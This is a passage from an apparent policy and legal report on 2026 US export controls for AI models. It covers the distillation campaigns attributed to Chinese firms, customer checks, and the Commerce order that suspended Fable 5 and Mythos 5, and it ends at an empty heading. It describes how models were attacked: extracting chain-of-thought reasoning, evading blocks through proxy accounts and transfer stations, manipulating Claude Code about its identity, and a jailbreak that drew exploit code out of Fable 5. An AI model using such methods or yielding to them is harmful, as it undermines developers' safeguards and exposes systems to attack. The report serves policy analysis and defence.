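Exporters and data centres do most of the checking under these rules, and both earn money from the sale. BIS can ask for their records, but section 744.24 does not require an outside assessor to verify them. Supplement No. 10 would have required an outside assessor to attest each year to much of an authorised data centre's security. Katten advises data-centre owners to write audit, suspension and termination rights into their contracts with customers. A developer could ask its cloud provider for similar rights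 and use them to inspect the provider's security, but a large provider may refuse.

BIS could also add security conditions to the licences it grants case by case, and may already do so. This would improve security mainly at sites that serve Chinese customers, or that non-US companies run in the countries BIS is worried about. A US developer's weights are more likely to be stored in a US cloud company's data centre in a country such as Norway. That data centre generally needs no licence for its chips if it stays below the threshold for restricted customers, so BIS would have no licence to add conditions to.

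## 2026: copying models through their outputs, and checks on customers

A foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights. It can open an account, ask the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In 2026, US developers and then US officials accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale.

### How distillation works

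The developer of a new model (the "student") sends prompts, such as programming problems, to a stronger model (the "teacher"). The developer filters out bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works, and trains the student on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each fragment of text in the teacher's answers. After enough examples, the student answers new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

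Leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. A developer can extract more training information from each answer than a customer can. If the original model gives one word a 60 per cent probability and another 30 per cent, the developer can train the smaller model on both numbers. A customer usually sees only the chosen word, and so needs more examples to train a copy.

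Outsiders particularly want the teacher's chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the result. Developers often hide or shorten this text. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes one workaround, asking the model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given.

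The student model has its own weights rather than a copy of the teacher's, and it learns mainly what the prompts cover. Millions of programming questions will teach it little about Portuguese law. Its developer also needs chips and a capable model to start from, and learns almost nothing about the cluster and chip designs that Linwei Ding took from Google.

The student may also not learn to refuse requests as the teacher does, because someone collecting useful answers has little reason to keep refusals. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards, but the student's developer can add its own. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, though many Chinese developers lack the computing power for extensive safety training.

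### Why protecting the weights does not help

A developer that met every requirement of RAND's SL5 could still have its model's capabilities copied through the model's outputs if it let the public query the model. ECCN 4E091 would not have helped either, because it put no new restriction on customers who only used a model over the internet.

Limits on outgoing data are a poor defence too. In the largest campaign that Anthropic has reported, the operators exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models between May and July 2026. Assuming 1,000 tokens per answer, they collected about 600 gigabytes of text, less than half the size of Kimi K3 in its compact format. Spread over three months and 3,500 accounts, that is about five tokens a second per account. Supplement No. 10 would have allowed this traffic because it passed through the kind of narrow interface the supplement recommended.

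### What the developers reported

In February 2026, OpenAI told US legislators that it had seen activity "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models, including by new, disguised methods, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026). Anthropic then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation, and gave totals in a 23 February post that longform.social quotes. In written testimony to a House committee that April, Mahmood said Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

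Anthropic's later figures concern Alibaba and DeepSeek. Anthropic accused Alibaba in a June letter to a Senate committee, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation. The September figures are from Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

| Accusation | Company | Accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Over 24,000 | Over 16 million |
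| June 2026 | Alibaba | About 25,000 | Nearly 29 million |
| September 2026, for May to July | Alibaba | Over 3,500 | Over 151 million |
| September 2026, for 14 days in July | DeepSeek | – | Over 12 million |

The two Alibaba totals may overlap, so they should not be added together. The method seems to have changed, since the accounts averaged roughly 1,200 exchanges each in the June accusation and about 43,000 in the September one.

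Anthropic linked the 3,500 accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt to extract Claude's chain of thought. The shared prompt is good evidence of a single operation, but it does not by itself show that Alibaba ran it.

Anthropic also said that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' questions to Claude without telling them, and had shown them Claude's answers. Ankura (2026), a consultancy, adds that the companies saved these exchanges as training data. Some of these exchanges contained sensitive information from multinational companies and people linked to governments. Customers who thought they were using a Chinese model may therefore have sent their data to the United States, which could be an export problem under their own country's law.

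### The accusation about Kimi K3

The US government took up the complaint in April 2026. The White House alleged in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

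In July, US officials accused Moonshot AI of distilling Kimi K3 from Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions. BIS was separately investigating whether companies such as Moonshot AI had obtained US chips illegally, which would need different proof. Moonshot AI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

The accusation, as Reuters reported it, came without technical evidence. Anthropic later gave it some indirect support by reporting, in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), that one illicit distillation case had involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. However, Anthropic suspended access to Fable for part of June, and Moonshot AI released K3 in July, so Fable 5's answers are more likely to have shaped the last stages of K3's training than the bulk of it.

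Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration defended open-weight models while accusing Moonshot AI of copying. White House adviser David Sacks went further, writing that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that leading US developers wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Sanctions could punish Moonshot AI but not recall the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

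### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published joint guidance for US developers under the title *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

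They list the US models that each company allegedly used. They say Moonshot AI took "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3 and used GPT-4o for the earlier Kimi K2. They accuse MiniMax of trying to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. They call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained through distillation.

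Companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They are also alleged to have sent requests through "transfer stations", grey-market services that hide where a request came from, using software that switched to another route if a US developer blocked one. They allegedly tested the answers for signs that the US developer had deliberately made them worse.

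Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with what the companies had released. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and DeepSeek had already released R1 in early 2025. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions of R1 and V3, but the agencies do not say so. The list for Moonshot AI also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems do not disprove the main allegation, but they are reasons not to rely on every entry.

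### What is documented and what is asserted

The developers are well placed to know what their customers asked, but they are less able to tell who those customers really were, and they cannot observe a Chinese company's training runs.

| Claim | Who can observe it | What supports it publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sent huge numbers of suspicious requests | The developers, in their logs | Detailed counts, which outsiders cannot check |
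| Particular Chinese companies sent them | Developers and agencies, by inference or from intelligence | Names and some description of the methods |
| Those companies trained particular models on the answers | The companies themselves | Statements by Anthropic and the three agencies |
| Distillation is the core of their development | The companies themselves | The agencies' inference from the scale of the campaigns |

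The last inference is the weakest, because the number of requests shows how much effort a company made but not how much its model improved. A good test would be to train the same student model with and without the teacher model's answers and compare the results, but only the accused companies could do this for their own models.

The agencies were also cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that a government can be aware of campaigns without directing them. The advisory does not show that a state actor ran the campaigns. On this evidence, the companies were copying models for commercial reasons, though their work may benefit the state.

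None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had called the April allegations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

### Theft, fraud or breach of contract?

The three agencies acknowledge that distillation is a standard technique, and US developers also learned from other people's work. After Anthropic's February accusation, xAI's chief executive Elon Musk said Anthropic was itself "guilty of stealing training data at a massive scale". Musk runs a competitor, but the comparison is fair, because a developer that trains on books without the authors' permission is in a weak position to forbid others to learn from its model's answers.

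There is also a good argument that copying a model through its outputs is mainly a contract dispute. The developer sells answers under terms of use that forbid training a rival model on them, and a customer who does so breaches those terms without breaking into any system. An ordinary answer is also difficult to call a trade secret, because the developer chose to send it to the customer. The hidden chain of thought is a stronger candidate, since the developer took steps to withhold it.

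According to Ankura, Anthropic said the operators typically created accounts with stolen cards, credentials and API keys. That would be fraud whatever they used the accounts for, and the contract argument does not cover it.

The US government has its own reason to act, which Just Security, a legal and policy journal, describes as keeping copied capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. That concern would remain even if every customer had paid in full. Export controls normally deal with who receives a capability, but the EAR have no entry for a model's ordinary answers.

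### When a model writes controlled technical data

Technical data can also leave the US through a model's answers, even when nobody is trying to copy the model. An engineer in Shanghai might ask a US model how to make a controlled component and receive instructions that an American manufacturer would need a licence to send him. The definitions of export and release were written with people and files in mind, so applying their general tests to a model's answers is an inference.

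The developer is most likely to count as the exporter. Under the EAR, the exporter is broadly the person in the United States who has authority to determine and control the sending of an item abroad. The developer decides which countries to serve, and its servers send the text. It could argue that it neither chose the text nor knew what it contained. This would help against a criminal charge, which requires wilful conduct, but BIS can generally impose civil penalties without proving that the exporter knew it needed a licence.

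Much depends on where the information came from:

| Case | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The model repeats instructions from an open website | No controlled export, because the information is published |
| It combines public facts into a working design that nobody has published | Unclear, but possibly an export by the developer |
| It invents a design that would not work | Probably no controlled export, because the text does not help anyone to make the item |
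| A contractor trains a model on ITAR drawings, and it reveals them to an unauthorised foreign employee | A release by the contractor |
| A user in Texas pastes a controlled drawing into a model hosted in Ireland | An export by the user |

The second case fits the rules worst. A company is supposed to classify technical data, identify the recipient and obtain any licence before sending it. But a model generates each answer as it sends it, so the developer cannot classify the answer beforehand. The model may also answer the same question differently an hour later, and usually no human checks the result.

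Deemed exports add a further difficulty, because the developer may know that a customer is in Ohio but not that she is an Iranian citizen on a student visa. If the model's answer contained controlled technical data, her immigration status would decide whether giving it to her was an export.

A developer can reduce the risk by training the model to refuse requests about the most sensitive controlled items, or by screening its answers with a second model. Both methods will produce errors, because someone has to judge whether the information is already public, and specialists may disagree about that.

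The contractor would do better to keep its drawings in a database and let the model look them up than to train the model on them. The system can then check each employee's export status before it fetches a drawing. If a model is trained on the drawings, nobody can reliably separate what one employee may see from what another may not, so the contractor should limit the whole model to people who are authorised to see all the drawings.

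### One set of customer checks

To prevent either distillation or unlawful exports, a developer must know who is using its model, so the same customer checks (KYC) can serve both purposes.

| Check | Use against distillation | Use for export compliance | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Links accounts that one operator controls | Allows screening against lists of restricted people and companies | Forged documents or a stand-in |
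| Ownership | Reveals a rival AI company behind the customer | Reveals a restricted parent company | A reseller or front company |
| Location | Finds users in countries the developer does not serve | Establishes the destination | A transfer station |
| Usage | Finds automated, large-scale questioning | Finds repeated questions about controlled items | Spreading requests over many accounts |

Identity checks are weaker than they look. Lawfare describes a market that supplies Chinese users with foreign telephone numbers, payment services and forged identity documents. If a forgery fails, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the verification in person. AI companies are only some of this market's customers, so most of the people a developer catches may be ordinary users who want a service they cannot buy at home.

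Usage is harder to disguise, because distillation requires a large volume of queries. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs from the advisory, including nonstop activity, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Splitting the work among more accounts weakens each sign but makes the operation more expensive.

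The agencies also advise developers to alter their models' answers subtly for suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer who came under suspicion would get worse answers and have no way to know. In an invented example, a developer has 10 million honest accounts and 25,000 fraudulent ones, and its software catches 99 per cent of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000. It would flag 24,750 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so nearly three in ten flagged accounts would be honest. The example supports confirming suspicions before degrading the service, particularly for customers who use the answers in medicine or engineering.

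Anthropic has also tried to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. According to Ankura, it encrypts and summarises Claude's internal reasoning, and stops new API accounts from editing instructions and tools in ways that trick Claude into revealing it. Neither measure requires Anthropic to identify the distiller, but customers with honest reasons to inspect the full reasoning also lose access to it.

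### The Singapore subsidiaries

A customer that is open about its identity can still present a problem. According to the Atlantic Council, the Financial Times reported in 2026 that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military, but the list restricts only Defense Department purchases and does not stop US companies from selling to them. The Atlantic Council concluded that a Chinese parent could lawfully get access through such a subsidiary.

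The three US developers set different limits on customers. The table is based on the Atlantic Council's account, except for Anthropic's ownership rule, which the company announced in September 2025.

| Developer | Location | Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Permits services in Singapore and Hong Kong | Permitted under its usage policies | Banned by those policies |
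| OpenAI | Restricts access in China and Hong Kong | Some permitted, where it can enforce its protections | Suspended Alibaba-affiliated API users in June 2026 on suspicion of it |
| Anthropic | Limits access in China and Hong Kong | Barred if more than 50 per cent owned by companies from unsupported regions such as China | Reportedly acted against distillation through Singapore subsidiaries |

A Tencent subsidiary that gave its real name and address in Singapore would pass identity and location checks at all three companies. Only an ownership check would distinguish it from a Singaporean bank, and Google and OpenAI might accept it even after such a check. They would then rely on its promise not to distil their models and on their own ability to detect distillation.

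Anthropic's rule is the safest in principle, and it removes the need to trust the subsidiary's promise. But it evidently did not prevent the campaign of 151 million exchanges, which Anthropic reported and attributes to operators linked to a company the rule already excluded. The rule may also encourage some companies to use transfer stations, where the developer no longer knows whom it is dealing with. OpenAI could suspend Alibaba-affiliated users partly because it knew who they were.

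That is a reason to watch known customers closely while keeping ownership checks. A subsidiary with an account can send many of its requests before anyone notices a pattern, and the developer cannot take back the answers. Excluding the subsidiary at least forces its parent to pay for proxies and false accounts, and to risk losing them.

The Atlantic Council recommends requiring resellers and business customers to disclose their ultimate owners. It also suggests tracking the executives and owners behind restricted companies, because they can easily set up new ones. BIS now expects chip exporters to obtain similar ownership information from foreign data centres, but the EAR places no general duty on developers to obtain it when they sell a model's answers to the same customers.

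## June to November 2026: export control of models by letter

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. Anthropic already barred Chinese-owned customers and searched for fraudulent accounts, but it did not know every user's citizenship, so it shut both models down worldwide. Is-informed letters became more important for model weights in November, when BIS removed ECCN 4E091.

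### 9 to 12 June: release and shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which had much stronger protection against misuse for hacking, was available to the public, while Mythos 5 was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

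Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) relays David Sacks's account of the government's side, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

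The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. The order took effect immediately and required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Within hours Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, but its older models stayed available.

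The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work. Anthropic said that when it repeated the tests, less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the order withheld very little that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

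Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had assessed the risk itself. He said this work belonged to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but they are hard to weigh without the assessment behind the letter.

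### 13 June to 1 July: exemption and return

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Two days later, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) released. The members asked whether Commerce had tested other developers' models against the same standard and who in the administration could decide to restore access.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) noted that he did not mention any change for Fable 5.

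Four days later he lifted the requirement for both models. According to DW, he said in a letter seen by Reuters that he did so because Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also wrongly blocks more harmless programming requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

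S&P Global called this a partial reversal, whereas the Congressional Research Service briefing *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) states that Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The legal requirement had ended, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other organisations could use Mythos 5.

### What the letter contains and what lawyers infer

Lawyers wrote about the order before they could read it, and some of their guesses were wrong. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) correctly expected Commerce to rely on the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the EAR. But the power it described concerns weapons of mass destruction, and Commerce used a different one. The table draws on two accounts written with knowledge of the letter's contents, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends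 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

| Question | In the letter | Left to inference |
|---|---|---|
| What did Commerce control? | The "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" | Whether this meant the weights, the answers or any use of the running model |
| What counted as an export? | Sending or taking the model abroad, or releasing it to a foreign national | Why typing questions into a model should count as a release |
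| On what legal grounds? | Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, on military intelligence, and the power to set interim controls on emerging technologies | How these grounds support a licence requirement for all countries |
| What was the danger? | No specific military-intelligence use | The Amazon jailbreak, which Anthropic and officials discussed publicly |

Under section 744.22(b), BIS can require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce applied the licence requirement to every foreign person, so a hospital in Denmark needed a licence because of a risk from Chinese or Russian intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern some factual basis but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

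The claim that access counts as a release is weaker still. It contradicted BIS's long-standing advice on remote use, set out in three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that were still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, but the Act had not become law when Lutnick used that power five months later.

Commerce could argue that giving a customer access to a model counts as a release because the customer can use it for distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay disagrees, comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, a model's answers should not count as a release of the model just because they could be used for distillation.

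Rozenshtein suggested that some individual answers might be controlled technical data, for example if they helped someone develop controlled tools for cyberattacks. This would justify requiring a licence for those answers, but it is a poor reason to stop a translator in Lisbon from using the model at all, unless Commerce could show that Anthropic's filters could not separate controlled answers from the rest.

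The interim-controls ground raises a procedural problem, because the statute requires an interagency and public-notice process before the government identifies an emerging technology. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process. Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same review by the State, Defense and Energy Departments as licence applications. His statement explains how BIS handles letters in general, but it does not settle whether this letter could also rely on the emerging-technology power.

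Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so a court may never decide these questions.

### How a missing identity check shut the models down

Anthropic cut off Americans, although Commerce had not ordered it to, because it had, in its words, "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A location check would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign persons in the United States, such as a British student in Boston. A passport check alone would not have been enough either, because a Brazilian citizen with US permanent residence is not a foreign person.

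Anthropic also had good reason not to guess which users were foreign. If a developer had 100 million users, half of them foreign, and a quick check wrongly passed one foreign user in a thousand, 50,000 people would get unlicensed access. At $374,474 per violation, the maximum civil penalty would be about $18.7 billion. BIS would be very unlikely to seek that much, but few companies would take the risk.

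Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of AI users. A developer would have to collect users' nationalities before an order arrived and be able to limit one model to verified users without affecting the rest of its service. A developer with these controls could have kept some customers connected on 12 June and added others as they proved their status.

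Asking every user for immigration papers would be excessive. It would create a large database of sensitive personal data, which a state might want as much as the model, and many honest users would refuse. A voluntary scheme seems better for the public service. Users who need uninterrupted access, such as a hospital's security team, could verify their status in advance, and everyone else would accept the risk of losing the model temporarily.

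Business customers can do much of the checking themselves, because employers usually already hold records of their staff's right to work. But knowing who the customer was did not suffice for Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw that model too, although it had only a few known partners, because those partners might employ foreign staff. Lutnick's exemption solved this by approving whole organisations, so nobody had to sort their employees by citizenship.

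### Foreign staff at the developer

The order stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, even in California. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government. Yet Commerce had its best legal argument for restricting employees who work directly with the weights. Customers see only the models' answers, but these employees can see the controlled item itself, which is probably a release according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

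Read literally, the exemption of 26 June let a foreign engineer at Anthropic work on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but left the licence requirement in place for Fable 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Lutnick's letter of 30 June ended the requirement for both models and expressly included deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

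BIS had avoided this problem in January 2025 by exempting most developers' staff from its rule on weights.

### What US law can do about weights without ECCN 4E091

Unpublished weights remain subject to the EAR after the removal of the entry. BIS still has several powers over them, but it has published no guidance on how those powers interact, so the table is partly inferred from the general rules.

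| Power | When a developer needs a licence to export weights | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| General classification | If the weights fall under another entry, or are going to an embargoed country or restricted recipient | Most weights are probably EAR99, which can go to most countries without a licence |
| End-use controls | If the developer knows of a prohibited use, such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in certain countries | The developer may not know what the recipient intends |
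| Is-informed letter | As soon as BIS tells the developer that it needs one | Binds only the company that receives it |
| Temporary list entry | If BIS places models of a certain kind in ECCN 0Y521, a holding category | BIS would have to define the models publicly |

Another entry might apply if, for example, a chip company trained a model on controlled designs and the weights could reproduce them. A general-purpose model is harder to classify. Technical data must be "required" for the development, production or use of some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that Commerce did not identify one in its letter to Anthropic.

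Under the January 2025 rule, a US developer applying for a licence to send its best closed model to a university in Brazil would have faced a presumption of denial. Now the developer probably needs no licence, unless it knows of a prohibited use or BIS has sent it a letter requiring one. If the recipient were a contractor for Chinese military intelligence, the end-use rules would require a licence even without a letter.

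BIS would have a much stronger case for a letter about weights than Commerce had in June. Sending a weight file to Brazil is an export in the ordinary sense, so BIS would not have to argue that using a service amounts to receiving the model. It would still have to justify the risk it cited, especially if it restricted every country again.

A letter, like ECCN 4E091, apparently cannot stop a developer from publishing its weights, though a company that earns its income from a closed model would rarely want to publish them.

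### The case for letters

The best argument for controlling models by letter is speed. Lutnick acted three days after Anthropic released the models, while BIS took 18 months to remove a rule that it had already stopped enforcing. If researchers found a jailbreak that let anyone attack a power grid, waiting for a public rule would be indefensible.

Secrecy also has a security purpose, since attackers could learn from a detailed public notice which safeguard to test. In this case it protected little, because Bloomberg published the letter within four days and Commerce had put no technical details in it.

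A letter can also target specific models. Lutnick's letter named two and left the rest of Anthropic's business alone, and he could withdraw the requirement without amending any regulation. The letter was far less precise about which people it covered. A letter limited to users in Country Group D:5 would have matched the military-intelligence rule more closely, and Anthropic already restricted access in China.

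BIS has used such letters to control chip exports for years. In April 2025 it wrote to Nvidia to require a licence for selling the H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to an article in the National Law Review. The only public record was Nvidia's notice to investors. Sales resumed that July, again without a public document. HSF Kramer (2026) says BIS is using these letters increasingly often.

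### No published standard and no security requirement

Commerce published no capability level that triggers an order and no test that a safeguard must pass, so a rival developer could not have learned from the June letter how to avoid receiving one. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

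Without a standard, outsiders also cannot tell a security decision from a political one. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since before February, when the department announced it would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order, according to Rozenshtein, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This does not show that Commerce acted in retaliation, but Commerce could have answered that suspicion convincingly by publishing a test and applying it to several models.

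The letter may also have affected companies that did not receive it. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release. When asked what would happen if the next developer declined, Kessler replied that BIS had ways to restrict a model's distribution and that companies now knew this. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the review can be after the order to Anthropic. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners.

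No reported term of the order required Anthropic to guard its weights better. The order restricted who could use the models or see the weights, while the later commitments mainly concerned testing, jailbreaks and sharing information with the government. A state actor that had copied the Mythos 5 weights could have kept running the model throughout the shutdown. BIS could use a letter to improve security indirectly by requiring a licence to send weights to a foreign data centre and making protection of the site a condition of that licence. This would not cover weights kept in the United States.

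Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reports that Kessler called the restrictions a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing leading models. Until those standards exist, letters are easier to justify as a brief emergency measure than a permanent policy. If a letter expired after two weeks unless BIS published its reasons and the conditions for lifting the restrictions, the government could still act almost as quickly, and other developers would learn what to fix.

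### The loss of access in allied countries

The order treated users in Britain and Russia alike. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning or contractual remedy. They argue that access to leading models is becoming part of national cyber defence, since defenders use them to find flaws before attackers do. They concede that the danger is mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings.

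The exemption initially favoured US organisations. From 26 June a French engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, but a French power company could not. At that month's G7 summit, President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". According to the Congressional Research Service, the shutdown reportedly renewed efforts in other countries to rely less on US technology.

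Supporters of the order could reply that an ally's network may be the easiest way for a Chinese or Russian intelligence service to reach a model, and that BIS warned in 2025 of theft from trustworthy companies in friendly countries. That argument is reasonable for weight files, because a theft can't be undone, but much less persuasive for remote access, which a developer can monitor and cut off account by account.

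Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run more models on their own hardware, and keep downloadable models in reserve. But the most capable downloadable models are Chinese, so a US order meant to keep capabilities from China could send allied customers to Chinese developers. In October China proposed its own controls on such models.

### China's draft of 16 October

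China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Most of the proposed rules concern parts of the AI industry, according to ChinaTalk (2026). Exporters would need a licence for 26 of the technologies and could not export the other 14. Those 14 include AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure.

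A developer would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- training took at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in ECCN 4E091;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- it has "global leading capability", meaning a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations of performance, safety, training efficiency or several other qualities.

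By 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, and the largest training runs were at about a fifth of it. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. A developer could avoid the second test by stopping at 1.9 trillion, but a strong model of that size might still appear in a top-ten ranking.

The draft also covers source code, model architecture and methods for more efficient training, which ECCN 4E091 did not.

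China's proposed control would not apply to technology that is already public, so anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it. ECCN 4E091 exempted the weights of a new model that its developer wanted to publish, but in China the developer might need a licence first if the ministries treat publication as an export. The ministries have not clearly said whether they do. Their registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk. Developers therefore have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

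One part applied immediately, requiring exporters from 16 October to register any export of the 40 technologies beforehand. Exports already under way must also be registered. The requirement covers selling or licensing a technology abroad and transferring control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that introduced such a system alongside a draft.

The ministries allowed a month for comments, and the catalogue changes were still a proposal in mid-November, when the journalists Luz Ding and Mark Anderson reported on developers' responses. Alibaba had introduced its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced their new models' offensive hacking abilities. The timing suggests that the draft influenced them, although Alibaba could also have had commercial reasons for keeping its best model closed.

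## Audits that could test security and export compliance together

No regime in force in December 2026 appears to require an outside auditor to check both how well a developer protects its model weights and whether it has exported them lawfully. The yearly attestation in Supplement No. 10 came closest, but BIS never enforced it and has since ended the authorisation it belonged to. BIS still checks exports, several newer laws and agreements deal with security, and a Justice Department rule combines the two tests for personal data.

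### What BIS checks

BIS's compliance guidelines for exporters list audits as one of eight elements of a good compliance programme. They suggest that companies regularly check their own classifications, licences and records, or hire an outsider to do so. The guidelines are voluntary, and BIS wrote them years before it first controlled model weights. BIS still relied heavily on companies after it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) describes the agency's approach as improving the industry's ability to monitor itself.

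BIS also carries out end-use checks, in which its officers visit foreign buyers before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive. An officer can count the chips in a data centre and compare their serial numbers with the export records. A weight file has no serial number, and the site could make another copy after the visit, so to check on weights the officer would have to examine access logs and key records, as a security auditor would.

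### The Justice Department's joint test for personal data

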